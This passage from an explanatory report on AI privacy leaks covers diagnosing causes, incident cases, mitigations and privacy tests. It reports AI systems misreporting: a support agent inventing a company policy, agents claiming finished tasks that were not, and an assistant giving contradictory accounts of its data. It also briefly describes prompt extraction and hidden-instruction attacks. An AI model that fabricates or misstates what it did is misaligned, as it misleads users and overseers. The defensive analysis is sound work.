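Suppose an investigator has ruled out three of the causes by checking Alice's files and login history and searching the web. Among the remaining causes, the investigator starts with a 98% probability for invention, 1% for memorization and 1% for crossed delivery. These numbers are made up for illustration.

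Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of each cause:

P(cause | finding) = P(cause) × P(finding | cause) ÷ P(finding)

P(finding) is the sum of P(cause) × P(finding | cause) over all the causes, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

The investigator then learns that the record is real. An invented record would match a real one once in 10,000 times in this example, while a memorized or misdelivered record would almost always be real. The three products are

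- invention: 0.98 × 0.0001 = 0.000098
- memorization: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01
- crossed delivery: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

They add up to 0.020098. Dividing each by this total gives about 0.5% for invention and 49.8% for each of the others.

Next, the man's bank confirms that it opened the account a month after the model's release. The model cannot have memorized the record, so that probability falls to zero. Only 0.000098 and 0.01 remain, which makes crossed delivery about 99% likely.

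| Cause | At the start | The record is real | The record is also newer than the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 98% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Memorization | 1% | 49.8% | 0% |
| Crossed delivery | 1% | 49.8% | 99% |

The last step assumes that a record matched by chance is as likely to be recent as a misdelivered one. In practice, misdelivered records are more likely to be recent, so 1% is probably too high an estimate of the chance that the model invented the data.

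The result depends heavily on how specific the record is. If it contained only details that an invented record would match 1 time in 100, the probability of crossed delivery would be about 50%. Lowering the starting probability of crossed delivery from 1% to 0.01% instead would have about the same effect. Selective reporting also matters, because someone who checks 50 invented people and reports only a match has a 0.5% chance of finding one, 50 times the figure in the example.

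### The Instinct report of September 2026

Instinct is a personal assistant that can read its users' email. In September 2026, screenshots appeared to show it revealing a stranger's data. A screenshot can show what appeared on the screen, but not whether the person exists or how the text got there, so no one could tell from these images alone whether Instinct had leaked real data or made it up.

The investigator would next ask the person named whether the details were right and when they were created. If the details matched a specific, recent record, the model would be unlikely to have invented them or memorized them in training. The investigator would then have to determine whether the system had delivered data meant for another user or the details had come from the user's own email, such as a long thread on which somebody had copied the user.

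Searching the mailbox might not settle this, because Instinct keeps its own copies of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Instinct* page describes an August report by Claire Vo, the founder of an AI product. Three hours after Vo disconnected Instinct from her Google account, it summarised emails it had already indexed. The stored emails reportedly ended before the disconnection, so the incident doesn't show that Instinct still had access to Gmail. But if the user in the September case had deleted an email or disconnected the account, the email's text could still have been in Instinct's index.

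Outsiders also can't run Instinct's model with its memory and tools turned off unless the company gives them access. The company could look up which stored items Instinct retrieved for that reply and which account each belonged to. An item from another account would show a crossed delivery, while one from the user's own mailbox would explain the stranger's details without a server fault.

Instinct's operator, Spear Street Technology, does not appear to have published a finding on the September report. Its known statement responds to an August complaint by Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of Moxxie Ventures, that Instinct had sent an email from her account without asking her. According to the AI Incident Database, the company said it took such concerns seriously and had changed Instinct to block certain actions. That statement does not explain whose data appeared in September, so the cause remains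 unknown.

### Why the assistant's explanation is not evidence

Alice will probably ask the assistant what happened. It may apologise for showing her another customer's data, or tell her that the man is fictional. Neither answer is useful, because the model normally has no access to the server's logs or other customers' accounts. It writes an explanation that fits the conversation, and a question such as "Was that another user's data?" suggests one.

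A finding changes the probabilities in the worked example only if it is more likely under one cause than another. If a model will output a confession whether or not a leak occurred, the confession does not change those probabilities.

For example, when a software fault logged Cursor users out of their other devices, an AI support agent called Sam invented a company policy to explain it. According to astral100's *IR #011*, Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell apologised within hours and said that no such policy existed. Some users suspected that the policy was real and that Cursor had blamed the AI after complaints, which shows how hard it is to correct such an explanation once it has spread.

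An assistant can also give contradictory answers about what data it has. In *ChatGPT Lost the Data and Kept the User*, Brinsa describes how Paul Hebert spent three hours using ChatGPT to organise documents for a legal case. ChatGPT gave him a chart with three rows and insisted that it had the rest of the data. When he asked where the data was, it said it did not know what he was talking about.

Agents with access to tools can be wrong about their own actions too. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of AI agents in realistic settings, describes several cases in which agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Even if an assistant has a tool for reading its operator's logs, the investigator should read the log entry rather than rely on the assistant's summary.

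### The strange conversations of January 2024

In January 2024, a reader of the news site Ars Technica found unfamiliar conversations in his ChatGPT history. According to Android Authority's *ChatGPT appears to have leaked private conversations* (2024), one came from someone having trouble with a prescription drug portal for pharmacy staff and contained login details and a store number. Others included the title of a presentation and details of an unpublished research proposal.

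Whole conversations had appeared in the reader's chat history, so the model was unlikely to have made them up. A server fault like the one in March 2023 seemed plausible, and Ars Technica initially reported that ChatGPT was leaking private conversations.

OpenAI said that somebody had obtained the reader's login details and that the strange conversations came from misuse of his account. Laptop Mag's *ChatGPT leaks personal data* quotes the evidence that the conversations had recently been created from Sri Lanka, around the same time as successful logins from there. OpenAI said this fitted a known pattern in which an outside service pools accounts to give people free access to ChatGPT. If so, the strangers had typed their private text into the reader's account.

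The reader doubted this. He used ChatGPT from Brooklyn, and Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT user discovers chat histories from unrelated users* reports that he had a strong, unique password. Someone is unlikely to guess such a password, but malware or a fake login page can still steal it.

The logins are the most useful part of OpenAI's evidence. If a server had only shown the reader another person's history, those conversations would normally have belonged to that person's account. If it had mistakenly put a user in Sri Lanka into the reader's session, the reader's account would have contained that user's conversations, but probably no successful logins from Sri Lanka at the same time. OpenAI's explanation is therefore the most likely one.

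However, the public had only OpenAI's description of its records. ChatGPT did not then let users review recent logins, so the reader could not check that description himself. ChatGPT also lacked two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity and might have stopped a thief who had only the password.

### What outsiders cannot determine

Outsiders can sometimes prove that data crossed between accounts. If Bob confirms that he typed an unusual paragraph at 2:02 p.m. and Alice has a screenshot of it from 2:03, it is practically impossible that the model invented the paragraph or memorized it in training. Alice and Bob still would not know which component failed, how many other people the failure affected, or whether somebody received Alice's data in return. Bob may never learn of the leak unless Alice or the provider tells him.

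A public status page seldom helps identify the cause. During the outage of 5 June 2026, when developers said that Claude had returned other people's replies, Anthropic reported elevated errors. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* points out that Anthropic did not say in its incident report that customer data had been exposed. TechRound reported that Anthropic was investigating the developers' claim, but gave no result.

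A status page that doesn't mention a leak is weak evidence that there wasn't one. In September 2026, Cloudflare's status page described only errors, although its service had leaked customers' data. Outsiders can't search other customers' requests to find one that matches a disputed reply, but a regulator can demand records, as Montana's attorney general has done with Meta.

### Which records a provider should keep

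Leaked text helps investigators find a fault only if they can trace how it got out, as Ibrahim and colleagues stress. Ibrahim's team could do this because they had recorded which request each canary belonged to. Real customers' messages contain no canaries, so the provider needs other records.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Private content it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Request number, account, time and model version | Which request produced the reply | Who used the service and when |
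| Identifier and owner of each file, memory and tool result in the context | Whether another account's data entered the context | Little, if the identifiers are random |
| Fingerprints of the model's reply and the reply sent to the user | Whether the reply changed or went to the wrong person after the model wrote it | None directly |
| Machine used, prompt length and cache entries reused | Whose data the request might have touched | Some information about usage |
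| Login times, devices and approximate locations | Whether somebody stole the account | The user's movements |
| Full prompts and replies | What the leaked text was and who first wrote it | Everything the user typed or received |

A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from a text. Identical texts have identical fingerprints, so engineers can compare two replies without storing either. But if the text is a phone number, anyone who steals its fingerprint could calculate the fingerprint of every possible number until one matched. Calculating fingerprints with a secret key, and storing the key separately, makes this much harder.

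Investigators can resolve many reports using records that contain no message text. An entry showing that Bob's file was in Alice's context establishes that his data reached her session, even if the log contains none of the file. At Cloudflare, only overlong prompts triggered the leak, so prompt lengths alone could have shown which requests to examine. Such records are much less useful for telling whether the model invented the data or memorized it, because the investigator needs to know what the reply contained.

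Investigators can learn more from full prompts and replies. In March 2023, OpenAI searched its logs for messages that had reached the wrong user. But any stored copy can also leak, as chat logs did in large leaks at DeepSeek and 302.ai. The exposed files at 302.ai also included business documents (Abdullahi, 2026, *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*).

A reasonable compromise is to keep identifiers, owners and login records for months, but full text for only a few days. A small group of investigators could have access to the text, with a separate log of who opened it. When a credible report arrives, the provider should suspend deletion for the affected requests, since the evidence may otherwise be gone before anyone examines it. Alice should also report the problem quickly, while the text still exists.

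Some business customers choose zero data retention, where the provider promises not to store prompts or outputs after answering a request. The provider may then be unable to show what a disputed reply contained. Privacy settings can have a similar effect. Cursor's bug form asks for a request number "with privacy disabled", which suggests that its staff can see less of a request made in privacy mode.

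Customers who connect their own software to a model can keep some of the evidence themselves. cside's *AI API security* (2026) recommends choosing zero retention for regulated data and recording details of each request and response, so that the customer can tell a model's mistake from a reply meant for someone else. cside sells monitoring software and so benefits from this advice, but the reasoning is sound. If the customer's record shows that a stranger's details were not in the request, the provider can't blame the customer's files without explaining how else those details got into the context.

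## Which failures each mitigation prevents

Once investigators know how a leak happened, the operator can choose a mitigation for the component that failed. Most mitigations act on only one component, so they don't prevent other kinds of leak.

### Removing repeated training text

Deduplication removes all but one copy of each repeated passage in the training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a passage with 10 copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one copy. If the rate grows with the cube of the number of copies, as these figures suggest, removing half the copies cuts the rate to about an eighth.

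They also compared a model trained on a web dataset with one trained on a deduplicated version of it. The second emitted about one-twentieth as much text copied from the training data. The tenfold difference that Xiong and colleagues cite comes from the group that built these models, so the two figures are not independent evidence.

Near-copies are harder to remove. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (*The mosaic memory of large language models*, 2026) trained models on canaries of 100 tokens and on altered versions of them. A version with 10 tokens replaced added at least 60% as much memorization as an exact copy, and one with 50 replaced still added 13–19%. They then searched a public dataset whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. A passage with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 copies with about a tenth of the text changed. If each near-copy adds 60% as much memorization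 as an exact copy, removing only the exact copies would leave the equivalent of 1,800 exact copies.

Facts can also survive deduplication when every copy is worded differently, because a program that compares wording would not recognise the copies as duplicates. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) added biographies of invented people to their models' training data. Models trained only on paraphrases of these biographies could still supply a person's details. With many paraphrases, the larger model supplied those details from a name alone more accurately than a model trained on exact repeats.

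Wei and colleagues also recommend diluting sensitive passages with more ordinary text and placing them early in training. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the passages less than models trained on 100 billion, and a model that saw them only in the first quarter of training no longer showed memorization at the end. However, in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, early canaries were sometimes more exposed than late ones, which suggests that ordering is a poor safeguard by itself.

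Deduplication reduces model-level failures that come from memorization. It would not have stopped Bing Chat from revealing its instructions in February 2023, because those were in the model's context.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can influence a trained model. Take two training sets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. Training is partly random, so either set could produce many different models. The training method is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

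P(result in *S*, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in *S*, without the record) + δ

and the same holds with the two training sets exchanged. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. The term δ is a small allowance for failure. The limit covers the model's replies as well as its weights, because the training data can affect a reply only through the weights.

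Suppose a model trained without Alice's record would have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing her account number in answer to some prompt. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so if δ is ignored, training on her record can raise that chance to at most about three in a million. With ε = 2, the limit is about seven in a billion. The true probability may be much lower than these limits.

Developers usually meet the limit by changing each step of training. The program calculates how each example would adjust the weights, shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, sums the adjustments and adds random noise. The noise hides most of the effect of any single example.

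Repeated records weaken the guarantee of differential privacy because it covers one record at a time. If Alice's record appears *k* times, each copy can multiply the probability by e^ε, for a total factor of up to e^(*k*ε). With ε = 8, two copies could raise a probability of one in a billion to about 0.9%, and with three copies the formula no longer rules out any probability. A phone number that appears in 40 documents counts as 40 records, even if no two documents are alike. Developers should remove duplicates before they rely on differential privacy.

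Google used the method throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, an openly available model with a billion weights. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives the privacy budget as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The team gave the model 50-token openings from about a million training samples and compared its next 50 tokens with the originals. They detected no exact or near copies, whereas all the Gemma models trained without differential privacy showed some memorization. If the sample was representative, the true rate of such copying is very likely below three in a million.

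The guarantee is weaker for repeated text because the team counted repeated sequences as separate records, and VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times. For seven identical sequences, the guarantee limits the probability of an otherwise one-in-a-billion event to about 0.12%, again ignoring δ.

Differential privacy also makes a model less capable. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 39.8%. Google's team compares VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

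Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) that models trained with differential privacy also state more falsehoods. They fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. For articles about AI, the share of claims supported by the originals fell from 37.7% without differential privacy to 31.6% with ε = 8. The noise added in training had spread probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. A model trained this way may therefore give a false phone number for a real person where an ordinary model would recite the true one.

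Some developers have reduced memorization without the guarantee that differential privacy provides. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Gemma 3 models memorized much less than their predecessors, and Google saw no personal information in the memorized outputs. Such a test covers only the passages the testers tried, while differential privacy limits the influence of every record. But if a developer uses differential privacy only for fine-tuning, it doesn't protect the pretraining data.

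This mitigation also prevents model-level failures from memorization. It would not have stopped Microsoft 365 Copilot from summarising confidential emails in early 2026, because Copilot read the emails in its context.

### Can a developer make a model forget?

If someone asks for their data to be deleted from an existing model, the developer can train a new one without it, but this is extremely expensive. Machine unlearning tries to get the same result by adjusting the existing weights. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues for reserving the name for methods whose result is practically indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data. It argues that much of what researchers call unlearning is suppression, in which the model stops producing the text in tests although its weights may still contain it.

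One common unlearning method reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the loss on the unwanted text, while a second term in the calculation preserves performance on other text. The second term keeps the adjustments small, so quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer possible values to save memory, can undo them. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of methods that protect a model's other abilities. The models retained on average 21% of the knowledge the researchers had tried to remove, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits, which allows 16 values per weight.

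Figures in *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) help explain why rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning. In a model with 8 billion weights, even a large unlearning step changed each weight by only about 10⁻⁶, while the rounded values were about 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ apart. If the weights are spread evenly between those values, such a change moves about one weight in 840 to a different rounded value. The rounded model is then almost the same as it would have been without unlearning.

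Further training can also bring the text back. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately a model predicted the text it was supposed to forget. Accuracy was 78.9% before unlearning and fell afterwards, but for two of the methods it returned to about 77% after brief fine-tuning on the forgotten text itself. An attacker who already has that text has little reason to extract it from the model. Fine-tuning on unrelated data restored accuracy more slowly, but it is more worrying for privacy because it doesn't require a copy of the forgotten text.

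Rounding a model's weights does not always bring back unlearned data. *KUDA* (2026) describes an unlearning method whose effects largely survived rounding to 8 and 4 bits, although the 4-bit models lost some general ability. A developer should therefore repeat the tests on the rounded version that customers will use. A company that publishes a model's weights must also expect other people to round and fine-tune them.

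Unlearning addresses model failures caused by memorized text, and only if somebody has identified that text. It would not have helped Samsung in 2023, because OpenAI held the text that Samsung's employees had typed, even if no model had learned it.

### Refusals and output filters

Developers can also train a model to withhold private text without trying to remove it from the weights. This training can also protect text in the context. Many of the newest models never revealed the secret string in the November 2026 tests described earlier. If the training also teaches the model to ignore hidden instructions, it can prevent combined failures such as EchoLeak.

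Refusal training does not remove private text from the model, so a new kind of prompt may still extract it, as researchers showed with ChatGPT in 2023. Refusal training also does not prevent leaks that bypass the model, such as the Open WebUI flaw.

An output filter is separate software that checks a reply before the user receives it. The simplest kind blocks exact matches to a list of protected text. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that blocked every exact copy of the training data. The model still leaked memorized text with small changes in style, sometimes even when the prompt had not asked for those changes.

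Other filters look for types of private data. One is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model that developers can download and run on a laptop. As de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, it reads a text once and labels each token, for example as "private address", "account number" or "not private". A second step chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, so that the filter doesn't remove only half a name. Operators can adjust this step to catch more private data or to leave more harmless text in place. They can also run the filter on training data and logs.

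De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the filter can miss uncommon names, new password formats and secrets broken up by other text. It can also remove the names of public organisations. They recommend it as one layer of protection and say it does not guarantee anonymity.

A filter can make better decisions if the operator tells it who may know what. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested a second model that was given the permitted scope of each answer and could keep the text, delete parts of it or refuse. The filter suppressed the measured disclosures. On 84 tasks with privacy requirements, it raised the share completed correctly from 21.4% to 54.8%, because deleting unrelated details was part of the task. It also led to more refusals on ordinary tasks. A deployed assistant seldom has such a clear statement of what it may disclose, so these results probably overstate how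 well the filter would work in practice.

Because the filter runs on the operator's servers, a leak is a combined failure if the model recites a memorized phone number that a working filter would have blocked. Filters can also catch some infrastructure-level failures, such as another customer's tax number in a reply, but only in text that they check. In the attack that Check Point Research described in September 2026, ChatGPT left the victim's emails on an internal server and answered the user normally, so a filter on the answer would have had nothing to block.

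### Keeping secrets out of the context

An operator can move passwords and access rules from the prompt into ordinary software. In OWASP's bank chatbot example, the payment system can hold the password and enforce the transfer limit. The model then has no password to reveal, and a user who persuades it to ignore the limit still can't exceed it. In the credential experiments described earlier, keeping strangers' logins out of the context was more reliable than instructing the model not to use them.

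Keeping private data out of the prompt can help with all four outcomes of the two-question rule. A password that is not in the prompt cannot leak when the model recites the prompt, when a server sends the prompt to a browser, when the model and server both fail, or when somebody publishes the prompt on purpose. But an assistant needs some private data to do its work. Muse could not have arranged a pickup for Matt Robb's keyboard without an address to give the buyer.

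### Ownership checks and separate tenants

An ownership check like the one OpenAI added to its cache has to run wherever the software reads private data, including caches, memory stores, search indexes and saved files. For shared records, the software checks a list of permitted readers instead.

A single missing check can expose all the data it should protect. If programmers write the check separately in 200 places and forget it 1% of the time, the chance of at least one gap is 87%. Putting the check in one component that every read must pass through is safer.

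Ownership checks prevent many infrastructure failures, as the repair of the shared memory service described earlier showed. They can also stop combined failures in which an attacker has to read another account's data. They cannot stop a thief who has logged in as the owner, which is how OpenAI explained the strange conversations of January 2024.

Separating tenants provides a second layer of protection if a check is missing. The operator can give each customer a separate database, container or encryption key. It can also give each customer a separate prompt cache, though this reduces speed somewhat. This kind of separation worked in the MemLeak and OpenRouter tests described earlier.

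Separation does not help when the attacker's text and the victim's data are in the same account. In EchoLeak, the attacker's email arrived in the victim's mailbox, which Copilot had permission to read.

### Keeping less for less time

Deleting chats sooner limits the damage from an exposed database, whatever caused the exposure, because deleted chats can't be stolen from it. If people use a service at a steady rate, the amount of text it stores is proportional to how long it keeps each chat. A provider that keeps chats for five years would then store about 61 times as many as one that deletes them after 30 days.

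Retention limits protect users only if providers follow them, and the limits have exceptions. Mireshghallah and Li report that, in autumn 2025, Anthropic could keep prompts flagged by its safety systems for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Deletion at Google took up to two months, and encrypted backups could remain for six months.

Short retention mainly reduces infrastructure-level failures, but it can also limit disclosure by design if shared pages expire. It doesn't protect text that a server is currently using. The Cloudflare fault, for example, exposed other customers' recent requests, which a service could still have held even with one-day retention.

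Zero data retention, the promise to store nothing after answering, goes further but is usually available only to business customers. Mireshghallah and Li note that customers with such agreements were exempt from the 2025 court order that made OpenAI preserve other people's chats.

The provider still has to hold the text while the model processes it, and the promise covers only that provider. An intermediary that passes messages to the provider can store them, as 302.ai did.

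### What encryption covers

Encryption in transit scrambles data while it travels between the user's device and the server, and encryption at rest scrambles data on disks. Both prevent infrastructure-level failures in which an outsider without the key reads intercepted traffic or stored files. Encryption in transit still leaves the size and timing of messages visible, which was enough for the Whisper Leak attack to identify conversation topics.

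A server with the key decrypts data whenever its software reads it. Encrypting the disks would therefore not have kept the Meta AI flaw from exposing prompts, because the servers would have decrypted the prompts before sending them.

Encryption may also cover less of the system than a user expects. Luo and colleagues explain that operators almost always leave the KV cache unencrypted when they process it, store it or move it between machines. The cache can take up gigabytes, and encrypting it would slow the service too much.

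### Confidential computing

Ordinary servers must decrypt data before processing it, and an administrator with enough access can then read it. Confidential computing uses processors that keep a program's memory encrypted and inaccessible to the rest of the machine. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. The user's device checks the attestation and sends data only if the software is trusted.

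Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its phones and computers. It publishes a log of the software its servers may run, and a device encrypts its request only for servers whose software appears in that log. Apple designed the servers to keep no user data after replying and to prevent its own administrators from accessing that data. Meta announced Private Processing in 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries, and Google announced Private AI Compute later that year for features on its phones.

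These systems prevent some infrastructure-level failures because they protect against a curious employee or an intruder who has taken over the machine that runs the protected program. They can also prevent some disclosure that is by design, because staff can no longer read chats that the operator's rules would have let them read.

The protection depends on the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD processors with this feature. With less than $1,000 of equipment connected to a server's memory, they extracted secret keys and could forge attestations, including ones that undermined Nvidia's protection for AI chips. Earlier that autumn, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham had defeated Intel's and AMD's protections on older memory with a device costing about $50.

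Both attacks require physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from the protection they promise. That exclusion matters because the operator, or the cloud company it rents from, has physical access to the servers. The researchers did not demonstrate the attacks on the chips Apple and Google designed for their systems.

Data can also leave the protected memory without any attack on the hardware, as with the KV caches that Luo and colleagues studied.

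Confidential computing, even on flawless hardware, does not make a model less likely to reveal private data in its replies. The processor decrypts the context so that the model can process it, and the model calculates the same probabilities as it would on an ordinary server. The system then encrypts the reply for the user, who can read all of it. If the reply contains a stranger's memorized address, the user sees the address even though the operator cannot. Researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT in 2023, and they could still have extracted the same data if OpenAI had run the model on such hardware.

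### The measures compared

The table shows what each measure can prevent under each outcome of the two-question rule. Even where the entry isn't "nothing", the measure may not prevent every such leak.

| Measure | Model-level failure | Infrastructure-level failure | Combined failure | Disclosure by design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Recital of text with many copies | Nothing | The same, when a filter also fails | Nothing |
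| Differential privacy | Recital of rare training text | Nothing | The same, when a filter also fails | Nothing |
| Unlearning | Recital of text that somebody has identified | Nothing | The same, when a filter also fails | Nothing |
| Training to refuse | Disclosure of memorized text or context | Nothing | Obedience to hidden instructions | Nothing |
| Output filters | Recognisable private data in replies | Another user's data in replies | Private data in replies | Private data that a user let the assistant send |
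| Secrets kept out of prompts | Recital of passwords | Passwords in prompts that a server exposes | Theft of passwords from the context | Passwords in published prompts |
| Ownership checks | Nothing | Records sent to the wrong account | Attacks that read another account's records | Nothing |
| Separate tenants | Nothing | Data mixed between customers | Attacks that cross between accounts | Timing leaks from shared caches |
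| Short or zero retention | Later training on deleted chats | Theft of old chats | Theft of old chats through an assistant | Access to old chats and shared pages |
| Encryption | Nothing | Intercepted traffic and stolen disks | Nothing | Nothing |
| Confidential computing | Nothing | Access by intruders on the host machine | Nothing | Reading by the operator's staff |
| Opting out of training | Later recital of the user's chats | Nothing | The same, when a filter also fails | Nothing |

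### What opting out of training changes

Opting out of training tells the provider not to use a user's future chats as training data. If the provider complies, later models cannot memorize those chats. The opt-out does not remove anything from existing models, though users often take it as a general privacy setting.

The chats stay on the provider's servers. The assistant needs them to show Alice her history, and the provider may keep them for security or legal reasons. A fault like the one at ChatGPT in March 2023 could still show her chat titles to a stranger. Even if DeepSeek had offered an opt-out and every user had chosen it, the unprotected database that Wiz found in January 2025 could have contained the same conversations.

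The confusion comes partly from how companies have designed their settings. Mireshghallah and Li note that ChatGPT had a single control for chat history and training until OpenAI separated them in April 2024. In autumn 2025, opting out of training at Anthropic also shortened how long the company kept consumer chats. The shorter period protected users from some server leaks, but the chats remained on Anthropic's servers until it ended.

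To protect a client's letter from both kinds of leak, Alice should opt out before she pastes it and delete the conversation when she has finished. Deleting the conversation won't recall copies the assistant has already sent to connected tools, and she may need to separately delete any facts it saved to its memory. It is safest for her to remove the client's name and account number before she pastes the letter.

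## Which failures each evaluation can detect

Operators still need to test whether these mitigations work, but each evaluation covers only part of a service, so a company can pass one and still leak data through another part. In the gateway tests of late 2025 described earlier, direct customers of the hosting company Fireworks did not appear to share a prompt cache. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a year later Fireworks disclosed its second security incident, which exposed customer data and some chats from Notion's AI assistant. The cache test may have been sound, but it could not have detected a breach.

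### How much a clean result can prove

Suppose an operator sends 10,000 test requests and none of them leaks. If every request has the same probability *q* of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of a clean result in *n* tests is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest leak rate that the result still allows is the one that would produce a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* ≈ 3/*n*

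The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0.

| Tests without a leak | Highest leak rate still allowed | Leaks in a billion requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But a large service handles far more requests than anyone can test, so random testing cannot rule out a fault that affects thousands of people.

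The formula also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones. Only overlong prompts triggered the Cloudflare fault, so a million ordinary prompts would not have revealed it, and the table's limit of three in a million would not have applied to the few customers who sent overlong prompts. Sending one overlong prompt and reading the reply would have been a better test.

The number of tests matters most for faults that occur at random, such as ChatGPT's mix-up of March 2023. If a fault always occurs under some condition, as with the missing check at Meta AI, one test can detect it if the tester thinks of that condition.

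### Extraction and system prompt tests

In an extraction test, the tester tries to make a model recite its training data. A pass means that the tester's prompts did not make the model recite any passage the tester could recognise. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT showed that both limits matter. The developer can also measure the exposure of planted canaries. This measurement doesn't require a clever prompt, but it covers only secrets that resemble the canaries.

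Outside testers who run extraction tests by checking replies against public documents can't recognise another customer's chat. If a server fault put a customer's message in a test reply, the testers would probably miss it.

A system prompt test has similar limits. Serpa and colleagues' agent failed to extract a secret string from 50 models, which shows only that each model withheld one string from that agent. The test can't detect a website that sends the prompt to every visitor's browser, as Open WebUI did. To find that fault, a tester has to inspect what the server sends instead of questioning the model.

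Testing the finished product instead of the bare model can also change the result in either direction. The product may have an output filter that blocks a prompt the bare model would recite, but it may also have tools, saved memories and web pages that add ways for the prompt to leak.

### Contextual privacy benchmarks

A contextual privacy benchmark tests whether a model can judge who may learn a fact. ConfAIde (Mireshghallah et al., 2023) was one of the first for language models. The first of its four levels consisted of questions about how sensitive different kinds of information are. At the hardest level, the model wrote meeting summaries and task lists from conversations that contained something one recipient was not supposed to know. In situations where people would keep information private, GPT-4 disclosed it 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%.

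ConfAIde mostly tested models by having them answer questions about short stories. PrivacyLens, a 2024 successor, had models act as agents that used tools to write emails and messages. A model could correctly answer that sharing a fact would be wrong and then share it while carrying out a task, so an operator learns little about an agent by asking it what it would do. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases even when instructed to protect privacy.

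The workplace scenarios in *PiSAs* also test agents. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate there, 19.3%. The percentages from these benchmarks are not comparable because each counts something different, so the drop from GPT-4's 39% does not measure progress.

A future model that leaked nothing in all 265 *PiSAs* scenarios could still, by the calculation above, leak in about 1.1% of similar situations. The model might also have seen published scenarios in its training data and learned the expected answers. *PiSAs* defines what counts as a proper disclosure, so a perfect score shows agreement with its norms, which may differ from those of a particular family or office.

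The benchmark also supplies the context itself and uses no retrieval software, so it cannot detect when an operator's retrieval software gives Alice's assistant a document belonging to Bob.

### LLAnalyzer: separate tests of the serving software

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the software instead. Their program, LLAnalyzer, described in September 2026, traced leaks by putting a new canary in each prompt. Each canary had 122 random bits, so an accidental match was practically impossible. The program first checked that the canary was not already in the memory or files it would search. Any exact copy it found after the model answered therefore had to come from that request, and the copy's location showed which software was responsible.

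A single request left 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt in the computer's memory. The researchers then had twelve users send requests in turn and searched the memory once at the end.

| | Without wiping | With wiping |
|---|---|---|
| Copies recovered | 110 | 78 |
| Text recovered | 10.8 MB | 3.4 MB |
| Users whose text the team recovered | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

The wiping was a 69% improvement when measured by the volume of text, but it did not reduce the number of affected users. It cleared some of the places where the software had copied the prompt, but at least one other copy remained for each of the 11 users.

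Running part of the model on a graphics processor did not help either, because ordinary software on the main processor still prepared the prompt. In the tested installation, LM Studio, one of the two desktop programs, saved prompts in a readable log on disk. The team found no more saved prompts after turning off the logging option, and found none in the Ollama files it searched.

A flaw in llama.cpp let one client restore another client's saved conversation. After each restoration, researchers had the model continue the conversation and checked whether its reply contained the other client's secret.

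| Model | Conversation restored | Secret appeared in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Nemotron | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Phi-4 | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

The server made the same mistake all 200 times, but the secret appeared in only 126 replies. A tester who read only the replies might have concluded that Phi-4 protected privacy far better than Gemma. At Phi-4's leak rate, another 50 trials would have had a 36% chance of producing no leaks, in which case the server would have passed.

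LLAnalyzer also measured how much sooner a model began replying when the server had already cached the start of the prompt. It scored the difference by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen uncached request takes longer than a randomly chosen cached one. An AUC of 0.5 means timing doesn't distinguish the two, and 1 means every uncached request took longer than every cached one. The AUC was 1.000 for all four models, both on the same machine and over a real internet connection, because caching saved 0.8 to 2.7 seconds while the connection's delay varied by only a few milliseconds.

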